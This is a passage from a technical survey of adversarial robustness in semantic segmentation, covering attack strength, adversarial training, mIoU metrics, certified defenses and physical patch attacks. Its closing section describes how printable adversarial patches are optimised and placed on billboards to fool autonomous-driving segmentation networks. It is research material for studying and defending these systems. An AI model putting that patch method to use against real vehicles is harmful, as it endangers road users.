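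Longer attacks with better losses have since removed most of the apparent robustness of ordinary models. Matyasko and colleagues attacked an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.25/255. After 300 steps, its accuracy was 22.1% under attack with cross-entropy and 7.2% under TsallisPGD. At 1/255, TsallisPGD reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They say it was a mistake to believe, as early work did, that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

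The belief also rested on the finding that perturbations made for one network rarely worked on another, which seemed to protect models whose weights were secret. *SegPGD* notes that a later attack made perturbations transfer much better. None of these results come from the multiscale Deeplab v2 itself, so it may still be more robust than its rivals of the time, but ten attack steps were too few to establish that.

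### Adversarial training under stronger tests

Adversarial training received the same scrutiny. DDC-AT divides pixels into groups as training proceeds and handles them with extra network branches. *SegPGD* introduced a simpler method, SegPGD-AT, which splits each training batch in two, attacks one half with SegPGD and adds the losses of both halves. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, a PSPNet trained this way on Cityscapes kept an mIoU of 13.0%, compared with 4.0% for one trained with PGD. Both used three attack steps during training.

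Neither DDC-AT nor SegPGD-AT withstood the stronger tests. For DDC-AT on Pascal VOC at 2/255, Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. Even 3.9% is a failure in practice, although they write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at this budget. The difference between the attacks matters more for partly robust models. At 12/255, the PIR-AT model in the earlier table had 45.3% accuracy under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA.

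Halmosi and colleagues trained their own SegPGD-AT models because the originals were not public. Half-and-half training gave near-zero accuracy on Cityscapes, and they found the same on Pascal VOC and with ordinary PGD training. In their main results at 8/255, no half-and-half model kept more than 0.51% accuracy, and most kept 0.01% or less. Training only on attacked images worked better but lowered performance on clean images. On Pascal VOC, for example, PSPNet's clean mIoU fell from 68.9% to about 24%.

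PIR-AT, the method of Croce and colleagues, avoids most of the performance loss on clean images that adversarial training can cause. A segmentation model usually starts training from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. PIR-AT starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trains the whole model on images attacked with PGD at 4/255. The UPerNet model reached 92.7% accuracy and 75.9% mIoU on clean images, compared with 93.4% and 77.2% after ordinary training.

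The choice of starting backbone matters most when the attack used in training has few steps. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the training data, a UPerNet with an ordinary backbone kept 2.6% accuracy at 4/255, while one with a robust backbone kept 86.7%. The ordinary backbone needed 300 passes to reach 86.5%. Needing fewer passes saves substantial compute because training with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training.

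At 8/255, PIR-AT has an accuracy of 71.7%, its best-known result, and an mIoU of only 34.6%. This is a loss of less than a quarter of its clean accuracy and more than half of its clean mIoU. Which figure better describes its robustness depends on how the evaluator weights classes, images and background.

### Pooled and per-image mIoU

Alongside the usual mIoU, pooled over the whole test set, Halmosi and colleagues report an average of the IoUs of individual images. With $N$ images, $K$ classes and counts for class $c$ in image $n$, the two versions are

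$$\text{pooled} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn} + FP_{cn} + FN_{cn})}$$

$$\text{per-image} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n}\sum_{c} \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn} + FP_{cn} + FN_{cn}}$$

In the per-image version, a class absent from both the true and predicted maps of an image gives 0/0, so an implementation needs a rule for it. The following example leaves such classes out of the average.

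Suppose two images of 1,000 pixels each contain only bird and background. The bird covers 500 pixels in image 1 and 20 in image 2. Under attack, model A labels every pixel of image 1 correctly but labels all of the small bird in image 2 as background. Model B labels the small bird correctly but labels 100 pixels of the large one as background.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1: IoU of bird, background | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.83 |
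| Image 2: IoU of bird, background | 0.00, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Per-image mIoU | 0.745 | 0.908 |
| Pooled IoU of bird | 500/520 = 0.96 | 420/520 = 0.81 |
| Pooled IoU of background | 1,480/1,500 = 0.99 | 1,480/1,580 = 0.94 |
| Pooled mIoU | 0.974 | 0.872 |

Model A scores higher on the pooled metric, and model B scores higher on the per-image metric. The small bird makes up 4% of all bird pixels, so losing it hardly affects the pooled IoU, but it is the only bird in its image.

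Real models show the same effect. Halmosi and colleagues tested a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images and the smaller of two PIR-AT models, both on Pascal VOC with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| | PIR-AT: clean / attacked | SegPGD, all images attacked: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mIoU | 72.1% / 32.8% | 23.3% / 5.9% |
| Per-image mIoU | 74.1% / 13.2% | 36.1% / 13.3% |

The PIR-AT model's pooled score under attack is more than five times as high, but the models' per-image scores are level. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the PIR-AT model protects large objects and sacrifices small ones. The predicted maps support this, since the attacks delete small birds completely but leave more of a large one. Halmosi and colleagues do not measure IoU separately by object size, which would be a more direct test.

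The per-image score can also mislead, because an attacker can lower it a great deal with errors that hardly matter. If a model labels a two-class image perfectly except for one stray pixel that it calls a cow, the cow class enters the average with an IoU of zero and the image's mIoU drops to about 0.67. Reporting both versions of the score, as Halmosi and colleagues do, guards against misleading results from either.

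### Combining several attacks

Taking the most damaging attack for each image gives the worst case for accuracy and per-image mIoU. It does not work for pooled mIoU, because the most damaging attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for the others.

Suppose a class covers 50 pixels in image 1 and 950 in image 2. On image 1, attack X leaves 20 of the 50 correct and adds no false positives, for an IoU of 20/50 = 0.40. Attack Y leaves 30 correct and adds 50 false positives, for an IoU of 30/100 = 0.30.

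| State of image 2 | Pooled IoU with X | Pooled IoU with Y | More damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 pixels correct | 970/1,000 = 0.970 | 980/1,050 = 0.933 | Y |
| No pixel correct | 20/1,000 = 0.020 | 30/1,050 = 0.029 | X |

Looking at image 1 alone would always favour Y. Finding the true minimum would mean checking every combination of attacks. With three attacks and the 500 Cityscapes validation images, there are $3^{500}$ combinations, or about $10^{238}$.

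Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead. They start with the single attack that gives the lowest pooled mIoU on the test set, then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack whenever this lowers the score. The search ends when a whole round brings no improvement, typically after five to ten rounds. The search takes little compute because it needs only the stored counts for each image and attack, but it may stop at a local minimum. The pooled mIoU that SEA reports is an upper bound on the worst-case score, because the attacks may miss the worst images and the search may miss the worst combination of the images the attacks found.

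### Counting the background

Evaluators also have to decide whether to score background pixels. Many exclude them from both training and scoring. Croce and colleagues object that we can't expect an attacker to alter only the pixels of objects, so a model has to be robust everywhere. They train all their models with a background class.

Background makes up 74% of the validation pixels in Pascal VOC, according to Halmosi and colleagues. A model that labels every pixel as background would therefore have 74% accuracy under any attack, slightly more than the PIR-AT model's 71.7% at 8/255. The constant model's mIoU would be only 0.74/21, or about 3.5%, compared with 34.6% for PIR-AT, so mIoU is better than accuracy for distinguishing a useful model from a useless one.

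Halmosi and colleagues recalculated the scores without pixels whose true label is background. The accuracy of the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images fell from 46.2% to 9.1% under attack, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to keep background pixels correct. The smaller PIR-AT model classified 53.0% of object pixels correctly under attack, compared with 86.4% on clean images.

Ignoring the background can also inflate a model's score. For an ordinary PSPNet on clean images, it raised the pooled mIoU from 68.9% to 78.8%, because false positives on the background no longer counted. A test that ignores the background would also fail to detect an attack that makes a model label empty road as people.

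### Robust models in 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods have not always been tested against attacks as demanding as these. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou et al., 2026) presents EroSeg-AT, which chooses pixels in nearly the opposite order to TsallisPGD. Its attack starts with correctly classified pixels where the model's confidence is below 0.8, then raises the threshold to 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two, so the damage spreads from low-confidence pixels to higher-confidence ones. It weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

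A DeepLabV3 model trained on Pascal VOC using EroSeg-AT with seven attack steps reached an mIoU of 71.5% on clean images. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, it scored 39.9% under ten steps of PGD and 26.6% under twenty. The same network trained with PGD scored 65.8%, 38.0% and 25.1% on the same three tests. EroSeg-AT scored higher than the other four training methods in every setting that Song and colleagues tested.

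The results for EroSeg-AT are weak evidence of its worst-case performance, because the strongest tests were twenty steps of PGD and of CW, an attack from image classification. Its score was still falling steeply when the number of steps doubled, as DDC-AT's did before it reached zero. Its training objective also combines the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, as did the half-and-half methods that failed under the attacks of Halmosi and colleagues. EroSeg-AT may do better than those methods, but showing this would require a test with an ensemble of attacks such as SEA.

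EroSeg-AT's scores cannot be ranked directly against PIR-AT's either. On PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, EroSeg-AT kept an mIoU of 21.9% on Pascal VOC under twenty steps of PGD, while PIR-AT kept 11.2% under SEA. These attacks differ so much in strength that either model could be more robust. The backbone also matters a great deal, since PIR-AT's 34.6% came from a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone.

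PIR-AT models have remained more robust to new attacks than DDC-AT models. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues still used them as the strongest robust models in their tests on Pascal VOC and ADE20K. Their attack, which combined several fixed values of $q$, reduced the UPerNet model to 71.2% accuracy and 36.3% mIoU on Pascal VOC at 8/255, close to SEA's results of 71.7% and 34.6%. On ADE20K, a PIR-AT model based on the Segmenter transformer still had 32.9% accuracy at the same budget, but its mIoU fell from 28.6% to 6.5%.

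## Guarantees for single pixels and for whole label maps

A certificate proves that no perturbation in a given ball can push performance below a stated level. It therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case performance, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For a label map, the strength of the guarantee depends on whether the proof treats the pixels one at a time or all together.

### One perturbation or many

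Compare two statements about a set $S$ of pixels:

$$\text{(A)}\quad \forall i \in S \;\; \exists\, \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon: \;\; m_i(x+\delta) \ne m_i(x)$$

$$\text{(B)}\quad \exists\, \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \;\; \forall i \in S: \;\; m_i(x+\delta) \ne m_i(x)$$

Under (A), the attacker can flip every pixel but may need a different perturbation for each. Under (B), a single perturbation flips them all. (B) implies (A), but not the reverse. Suppose brightening an image flips one pixel and darkening it flips another. The attacker can flip either pixel but not both at once, because the model receives only one image.

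The same distinction applies to counts. The number of labels that survive the worst single perturbation is at least the number that survive when the attacker may choose a new perturbation for every pixel:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[m_i(x+\delta) = m_i(x)] \;\ge\; \sum_i \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[m_i(x+\delta) = m_i(x)]$$

In the brightening example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) criticise existing certificates for computing the right side, which is correct but too pessimistic.

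The order of the quantifiers makes no difference when every pixel has a certificate, because "for every pixel, no perturbation flips it" means the same as "no perturbation flips any pixel". No perturbation can then meet the existence criterion, provided that the clean prediction is the reference or the model labels the clean image perfectly.

If a certificate guarantees that at least $k$ of $d$ pixels keep a correct label under every perturbation in the ball, the pixel error never exceeds $(d-k)/d$, so no attack can meet a fractional criterion with $\theta$ at or above that value. A certified accuracy of 80% on an image rules out success at $\theta = 0.2$ and above but not at $\theta = 0.1$. The certificate need not identify which pixels stay correct. In the brightening example, every perturbation leaves one of the two labels correct, but neither label stays correct under all of them.

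### SegCertify: a vote at every pixel

Exact verification of neural networks does not scale to large segmentation models, so the first certificates for realistic networks were statistical. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had introduced for classifiers in 2019. Randomized smoothing replaces a model with the majority vote of its outputs on many noisy copies of the image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a label wins with probability $p$, moving the image by $\delta$ cannot push that probability below

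$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps a majority as long as this is above one half, which holds whenever $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.75$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 0.674 \approx 0.17$.

The two obvious ways to apply this to a label map both fail. Treating the whole map as one class fails because the class changes whenever a single pixel's label changes. Certifying each pixel and taking the smallest radius fails because one unstable pixel leaves the whole image with a tiny radius or none.

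The second approach also has a statistical problem, because the evaluator can only estimate $p$ from samples, and each estimate has a small chance $\alpha$ of being too optimistic. With $\alpha = 0.001$ per pixel, a Cityscapes image of 2,097,152 pixels could have about 2,100 false certificates.

The SegCertify algorithm fixes a threshold $\tau$ in advance and refuses to label pixels that do not clear it:

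1. Run the network on a few noisy copies of the image (10 in the image experiments) and note the most frequent label at each pixel as a guess.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets the guessed label. Reusing the first copies would bias the count in favour of the guess.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only $\tau$.
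4. Correct the p-values for the number of pixels, so that the chance of even one false certificate in the image is at most $\alpha$.
5. Output the guessed label where the corrected test succeeds and abstain elsewhere. All labelled pixels share the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, tests each of $N$ pixels at level $\alpha/N$. SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The Holm correction never certifies fewer pixels than Bonferroni, but in these experiments it reduced abstentions by less than two percentage points.

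Stable pixels can still be certified after the correction because their p-values are very small. With $\tau = 0.75$, $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a pixel needs 89 of the 100 votes when tested alone and 98 under Bonferroni's correction for a full-size Cityscapes image. Higher thresholds require more samples. With 300 samples, even a unanimous vote cannot establish a $\tau$ above about 0.93, and Fischer and colleagues saw certified accuracy collapse just beyond 0.92 with this number.

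The table gives results for HRNetV2 on 100 Cityscapes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. At quarter scale, the network processes a shrunken noisy image, and its output is enlarged before the vote. Abstentions do not count as correct, and the mIoU is averaged over images.

| Network scale | $\sigma$ | Copies | $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
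| Full, ordinary model | – | – | none | 97% | 0.81 | – | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Full | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 82% | 0.43 | 13% | 71 |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains why the quarter-scale network can handle $\sigma = 0.5$ and the full-scale one cannot. Both networks were trained with noise of only 0.25.

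A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. In the third row, 34% of pixels are correct and 40% have no label, so roughly a quarter have a certified wrong label. Abstention can also improve mIoU without improving accuracy, because a pixel without a label cannot be a false positive for any class. At full scale with $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified mIoU is 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the same noise-trained network without smoothing.

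The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, which states that a certified pixel's output stays the same throughout the ball. The radius only ensures that the label's probability stays above one half. On an attacked image, that probability can fall from above $\tau$ to barely above one half, where SegCertify would probably abstain. An attacker inside the ball may therefore be able to make SegCertify abstain on certified pixels, but has at most a small chance of making it give them a different label.

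### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

If noise makes a pixel's predicted label alternate between car and truck, SegCertify abstains, even though both are vehicles. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) certify the broader label in such cases. Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, uses a label hierarchy in which, for example, a bus is a vehicle and a vehicle is a dynamic obstacle.

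AdaptiveCertify uses the first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap between the average probabilities of each pixel's two leading classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label level it assigns to the pixel. It then draws fresh copies, converts each vote to the assigned level and tests the counts as SegCertify does. If a pixel gets 55 votes for car and 45 for truck, neither label passes, but the coarser label vehicle gets all 100 votes. AdaptiveCertify uses the same radius formula as SegCertify.

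Plain certified accuracy would reward an algorithm for calling everything an obstacle, so Anani and colleagues introduce certified information gain (CIG). A correct certified label that covers $G$ of the $K$ original classes earns

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log K}$$

and an abstention or a wrong label earns nothing. With 19 classes, a label that covers person and rider earns 0.76 of a point. For SegCertify, CIG equals certified accuracy. The table compares the algorithms on 200 images per dataset. The rows at radius 0.34 use $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 copies, and those at 0.41 use $\sigma = 0.25$ and 500 copies, so the larger radius is the easier setting.

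| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Abstentions: SegCertify / AdaptiveCertify | CIG: SegCertify / AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 26% / 15% | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Cityscapes | 0.41 | 12% / 9% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 0.34 | 45% / 32% | 0.31 / 0.35 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 0.41 | 31% / 25% | 0.53 / 0.56 |

Abstentions fall much more than CIG rises because some of the new labels are wrong and the correct ones earn only partial credit. Anani and colleagues chose the gap thresholds for each dataset to maximise CIG, which favours their algorithm on that metric. Coarse certificates are most useful when the distinction they lose does not affect the decision. For example, a certified "human" label rules out an attack that changes a pedestrian's label to road, but not one that changes it to rider, and a car should brake for both pedestrians and riders.

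### Collective certificates

SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify certify each pixel separately and count the certified pixels, so the count allows a different perturbation of the image for each pixel. To guarantee more correct pixels, a certificate has to show that attacking one pixel uses up some of the perturbation budget available for attacking others.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) proves that radii alone cannot rule out one image flipping many pixels at once. If we know only that each pixel $i$ keeps its label inside a ball of radius $r_i$, then an image at distance $\epsilon$ from the original lies outside every ball with $r_i \le \epsilon$ and could flip all those pixels.

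Locality provides the missing information. If the predictions for two pixels depend on separate parts of the image, an attacker must use some of the perturbation budget in each part to change both. *Collective Robustness Certificates* applies this to models where each output depends only on a limited part of the input. Its evidence comes from graphs. On the Citeseer citation network, the average number of certifiable changes to the data rose from 7 to 351.

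Many segmentation networks can use the whole image but rely mostly on what is near each pixel. Localized smoothing builds on this by dividing the image into grid cells and voting on each cell's labels separately, with weak noise near the cell and strong noise far away. The certificate for a pixel is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. With noise of standard deviation $s_d$ at input value $d$, the label survives if

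$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{s_d^2} < \left(\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)^2$$

A change close to the pixel uses up this allowance quickly, and a distant change hardly touches it.

Suppose one pixel lies in the left half of an image and another in the right. For each pixel, the smoothing noise has standard deviation 0.15 in the pixel's own half and 1.0 in the other half, and $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 1$. A perturbation of norm 0.15 in the left half could change the left pixel's label, and the same holds for the right. The smallest perturbation that could change both labels has a squared norm of about 0.022 in each half, for a total norm of about 0.21. For budgets from 0.15 up to that value, separate certificates protect neither pixel, but the joint certificate guarantees that at least one of them keeps its label.

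Certifying a whole image is an optimisation problem in which the attacker distributes the perturbation budget over the image to break as many pixel certificates as possible. Schuchardt and colleagues group pixels to shrink the problem and relax it to a linear program, whose solution may understate the number of protected pixels but never overstates it.

The localized smoothing experiments used a U-Net on 100 Pascal VOC images at half size, with $\ell_2$ perturbations. In one configuration, counting the pixels certified separately gave no guarantees beyond a budget of 0.45, while the linear program extended the guarantees to 1.15. The comparison with SegCertify depends on the number of samples. With 10,240 samples per pixel for both methods, localized smoothing gave a better trade-off between mIoU and certified radius for models with an mIoU above 35.3%. One setting had an mIoU 6.1 percentage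 points higher than SegCertify's and a slightly larger average certified radius.

However, localized smoothing on a 3 × 5 grid needs a separate noise distribution for each of the 15 cells, and so 15 times as many noisy images. When SegCertify was given the same total of 153,600 noisy images, it did better for most models, and localized smoothing kept its lead only in parts of the high-accuracy range. The U-Net was local enough for localized smoothing to work, but not enough to make up for the extra sampling.

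### A Lipschitz bound on the whole map

Massena and colleagues also make the pixels share one budget, but they need neither noise nor locality. They build a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of all class scores at all pixels. A perturbation within budget $\epsilon$ can therefore change the scores by at most $L\epsilon$ in total.

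Let $M_i$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores at pixel $i$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by $M_i/2$ each, which is a change of norm $M_i/\sqrt{2}$. A correctly labelled pixel therefore has a certified radius of

$$R_i = \frac{M_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

and a pixel that is already wrong has a radius of zero. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squared costs of flipping several pixels add up. One perturbation can flip all the pixels in a set only if

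$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

To find the largest number that could fall, the method sorts the pixels by radius and spends the budget on the weakest first.

Suppose three pixels have $\ell_2$ radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.55. Pixel-by-pixel certificates protect none of them, because the budget exceeds every radius. The joint bound compares the sum of the squared radii with the squared budget, 0.3025. The first two sum to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which is below that limit, but adding the third brings the total to 0.50, which exceeds it. The joint bound therefore guarantees that at least one of the three pixels keeps its predicted label.

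| Budget | Squared budget | Protected pixel by pixel | Protected by the joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.2025 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 |

The joint bound does not show which pixel keeps its label. With a budget of 0.55, the attacker could flip even the pixel with radius 0.5 by targeting it alone, so none of the three is individually guaranteed to keep its label. Adding the radii is valid only because all three come from one Lipschitz constant for the whole output. If they came from three separate certificates, a single perturbation of norm 0.5 might flip all three pixels.

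The same sorted list gives a lower bound on the robustness radius for a fractional criterion. To flip all three pixels, the attacker needs a budget of at least $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$. The true radius may be larger, because the bound allows for every score change of norm $L\epsilon$, including many that no image in the ball can produce.

Massena and colleagues compared a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 with SegCertify applied to an unconstrained version, on 1024 × 1024-pixel Cityscapes images. They counted abstentions as errors.

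| $\ell_2$ budget | Method | Noisy copies | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | none | 81.80% | about 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | none | 77.34% | about 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 |

At a budget of 0.1, the Lipschitz bound nearly matches SegCertify's best result and is about 600 times faster to compute. It also holds with certainty, while SegCertify's guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. At a budget of 0.17, the Lipschitz result is 7.5 points lower. The SegCertify figures come from 100 images and the Lipschitz figures from the whole test set, so a difference of a point or two means little.

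Smoothing accounts for only part of the factor of 600, because 80 copies require only 80 runs of the network. In the original SegCertify experiments, computing the p-values also took about 30 seconds per full-size image, using code that Fischer and colleagues had not optimised for speed. Computing them faster would narrow the gap but not close it.

The Lipschitz constraint also lowers accuracy. On clean Cityscapes images, the constrained network reached 92.07% accuracy and 51.80% mIoU when trained for accuracy, compared with 94.41% and 64.55% for the same architecture without the constraint. This constrained network was still not robust enough to certify at useful perturbation budgets, so the certified networks sacrifice more clean accuracy for larger margins.

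Certified accuracy over all pixels, like ordinary accuracy, can hide a lack of protection for small classes. For the person class on Cityscapes, the certified IoU is 47.37% on clean images and 31.76% at a budget of 0.01. At a budget of 0.1 it is only 3.83%, although the certified pixel accuracy is still 81.80%. The IoU bound for this class has to cover the case where the attacker uses the entire budget to remove people from the prediction or add false ones, and people cover few pixels.

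Massena and colleagues also certified a model that finds polyps in endoscopy images of 256 × 256 pixels. The certified miss rate is an upper bound on the share of polyp pixels that an attacker can make the model miss. It is 61.2% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, 76.8% at 0.2 and 87.1% at 0.3. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 0.06/255, so even for a change this small the certificate cannot rule out that the model misses most of a polyp. Actual attacks may do much less damage. On pet photographs, where Massena and colleagues also ran attacks, the gap between the certified bound and the measured effect of the attacks widened as the budget grew.

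### Guarantees for sampled perturbations

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* certifies ordinary networks without noise votes or Lipschitz constraints, but changes what the guarantee covers. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution over the allowed perturbations, draws $m$ of them and gives each resulting output a score, such as its distance from a reference set. Conformal inference, a general statistical technique, then turns these scores into a limit for future samples. If $R_{(\ell)}$ is the $\ell$-th smallest score and $\nu$ the share of exceptions that the evaluator accepts, then

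$$\Pr\Big[\Pr\big[R_{\text{new}} \le R_{(\ell)}\big] > 1-\nu\Big] > 1 - \text{betacdf}_{1-\nu}(\ell,\ m+1-\ell)$$

where betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, evaluated at $1-\nu$. With 1,000 samples and the largest score as the limit, the last term is $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$ for $\nu = 0.01$. The evaluator can thus be 99.996% confident that more than 99% of further samples will stay within the limit.

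The method builds a convex hull around one batch of sampled outputs, because a simple box would be far too loose for millions of class scores. It adds a "clipping block" to the network to get a substitute model with a known range of outputs, then widens this range by a conformal limit on the difference between the substitute and the original network. A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores higher than all others everywhere in the resulting set. The set covers all pixels together, so the method needs no correction for millions of separate tests.

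Both this method and SegCertify rely on sampling, but their probabilities mean different things. SegCertify's 99.9% is the confidence that its certificates are valid, and a valid certificate covers every perturbation in the ball. The conformal guarantee covers only a large share of the perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution. If one perturbation in a million ruins the label map, a pixel can still pass at $\nu = 0.01$, but an attacker does not draw at random and may find that perturbation by following the gradient with PGD. The method therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but it cannot rule out that a deliberate attacker meets the existence criterion or a fractional one.

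### Changes outside the ball

All the certified radii above are small in everyday terms. Raising every colour value of a 1024 × 1024 image by 1/255, an invisible change in brightness, gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 7, over 40 times the budget of 0.17. These certificates do not cover that change, although a model may well withstand it. They also do not cover an object placed in the scene, and certified defences against patches need different arguments.

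Smoothing can cover other kinds of change if the evaluator replaces the Gaussian noise with random versions of that change. Fischer and colleagues did this for rotations of three-dimensional point clouds, where a model labels the parts of an object such as a chair. For rotations with a parameter radius of about 0.085 radians, or 5 degrees, they certified 69% of points as correct and abstained on 16%. The ball here contains rotation angles instead of colour values, and the certificate covers only rotations.

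## Patch attacks: a limited area instead of a limited size

An attacker who puts up a poster beside a road changes only a small part of the camera's image, but can change that part completely. An epsilon ball describes this attack badly because it limits how much each colour value may change. The patch threat model instead limits how many pixels the attacker may alter.

### The patch threat model

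Fix a patch size of $H' \times W'$ pixels, smaller than the image. The attacker chooses the patch's content $p$, with any colour values from 0 to 1, and its location $l$. If $Q_l$ is the set of pixels the patch covers there, the attacked image is

$$A(x,p,l)_i = \begin{cases} p_{i-l} & \text{if } i \in Q_l \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a patch attack, worst-case performance is the lowest score over all patch contents and locations. A 200 × 200 pixel patch has about 1.5 million possible locations in a full-size Cityscapes image. A threat model may also fix the location, for example on a billboard.

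Such a patch covers 1.9% of the image and contains 120,000 colour values. If each differs from the original by 0.5, the change has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.5 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 173. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives norms of only 0.031 and about 79. A small $\ell_\infty$ ball therefore contains a patched image only if the patch looks almost exactly like what it covers. It also contains images that no patch attacker can produce, such as one in which every pixel is slightly brighter.

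Patch attacks also differ from unrestricted attacks. An unrestricted attacker may alter every pixel, as long as the image stays realistic and its correct label map is clear. A patch attacker must leave 98.1% of the pixels here unchanged, but the patch need not look realistic. Patch attacks are therefore a separate category, with a limit on the area changed but not on the size of the change within it.

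### From a digital patch to a printed one

A camera in a moving car sees a poster from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern that works in only one exact position is useless on the street. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by optimising the patch's average effect over many random conditions. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, adapted it to segmentation:

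$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\zeta,\,\eta}\; L\big(f(g(x, \zeta(p), \eta)),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is a training image with true label map $y$, $\zeta$ is a random change in the patch's appearance, such as noise or a change in brightness, and $\eta$ is a random placement. The function $g$ pastes the patch into the image. The attacker optimises a single patch for all images, taking small gradient steps much as in PGD, but summing the gradients from several patched images at each step.

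In the Cityscapes experiments, the patch varied in size by 20% either way and its centre moved by at most half the patch's width or height. The random placements included no rotation or change of perspective.

For attacks on a known location, Nesti and colleagues designed a scene-specific attack that computes the patch's exact position instead of placing it at random. It gets the positions of the camera and a billboard from CARLA, a driving simulator, calculates where the billboard's corners fall in each image, and warps the patch to fit. The attacker needs a digital model of the street, which takes some manual work to build.

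Printing adds constraints of its own, because printers cannot reproduce every colour and both printer and camera blur fine noise. The supplementary material by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) describes one penalty for unprintable colours and another for differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_S = \sum_{i,j} \big[(p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + (p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j})^2\big]$$

In practice they gave the colour penalty a weight of zero, but found smoothness crucial for patches that had to work in the real world.

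They also changed the loss to exclude pixels covered by the patch, so errors there don't contribute to it. The new loss normalises the gradients from correctly and incorrectly classified pixels separately, and weights the gradients from the correct pixels by the share of pixels still classified correctly. In a test on ICNet, a network built for real-time use, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the data, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

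### Results on images, in a simulator and on a street

The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for a patch of 200 × 400 pixels, which covers 3.8% of the image. BiSeNet and DDRNet are also real-time networks.

| Model | Clean | Random pattern | Patch with EOT | Patch without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
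| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

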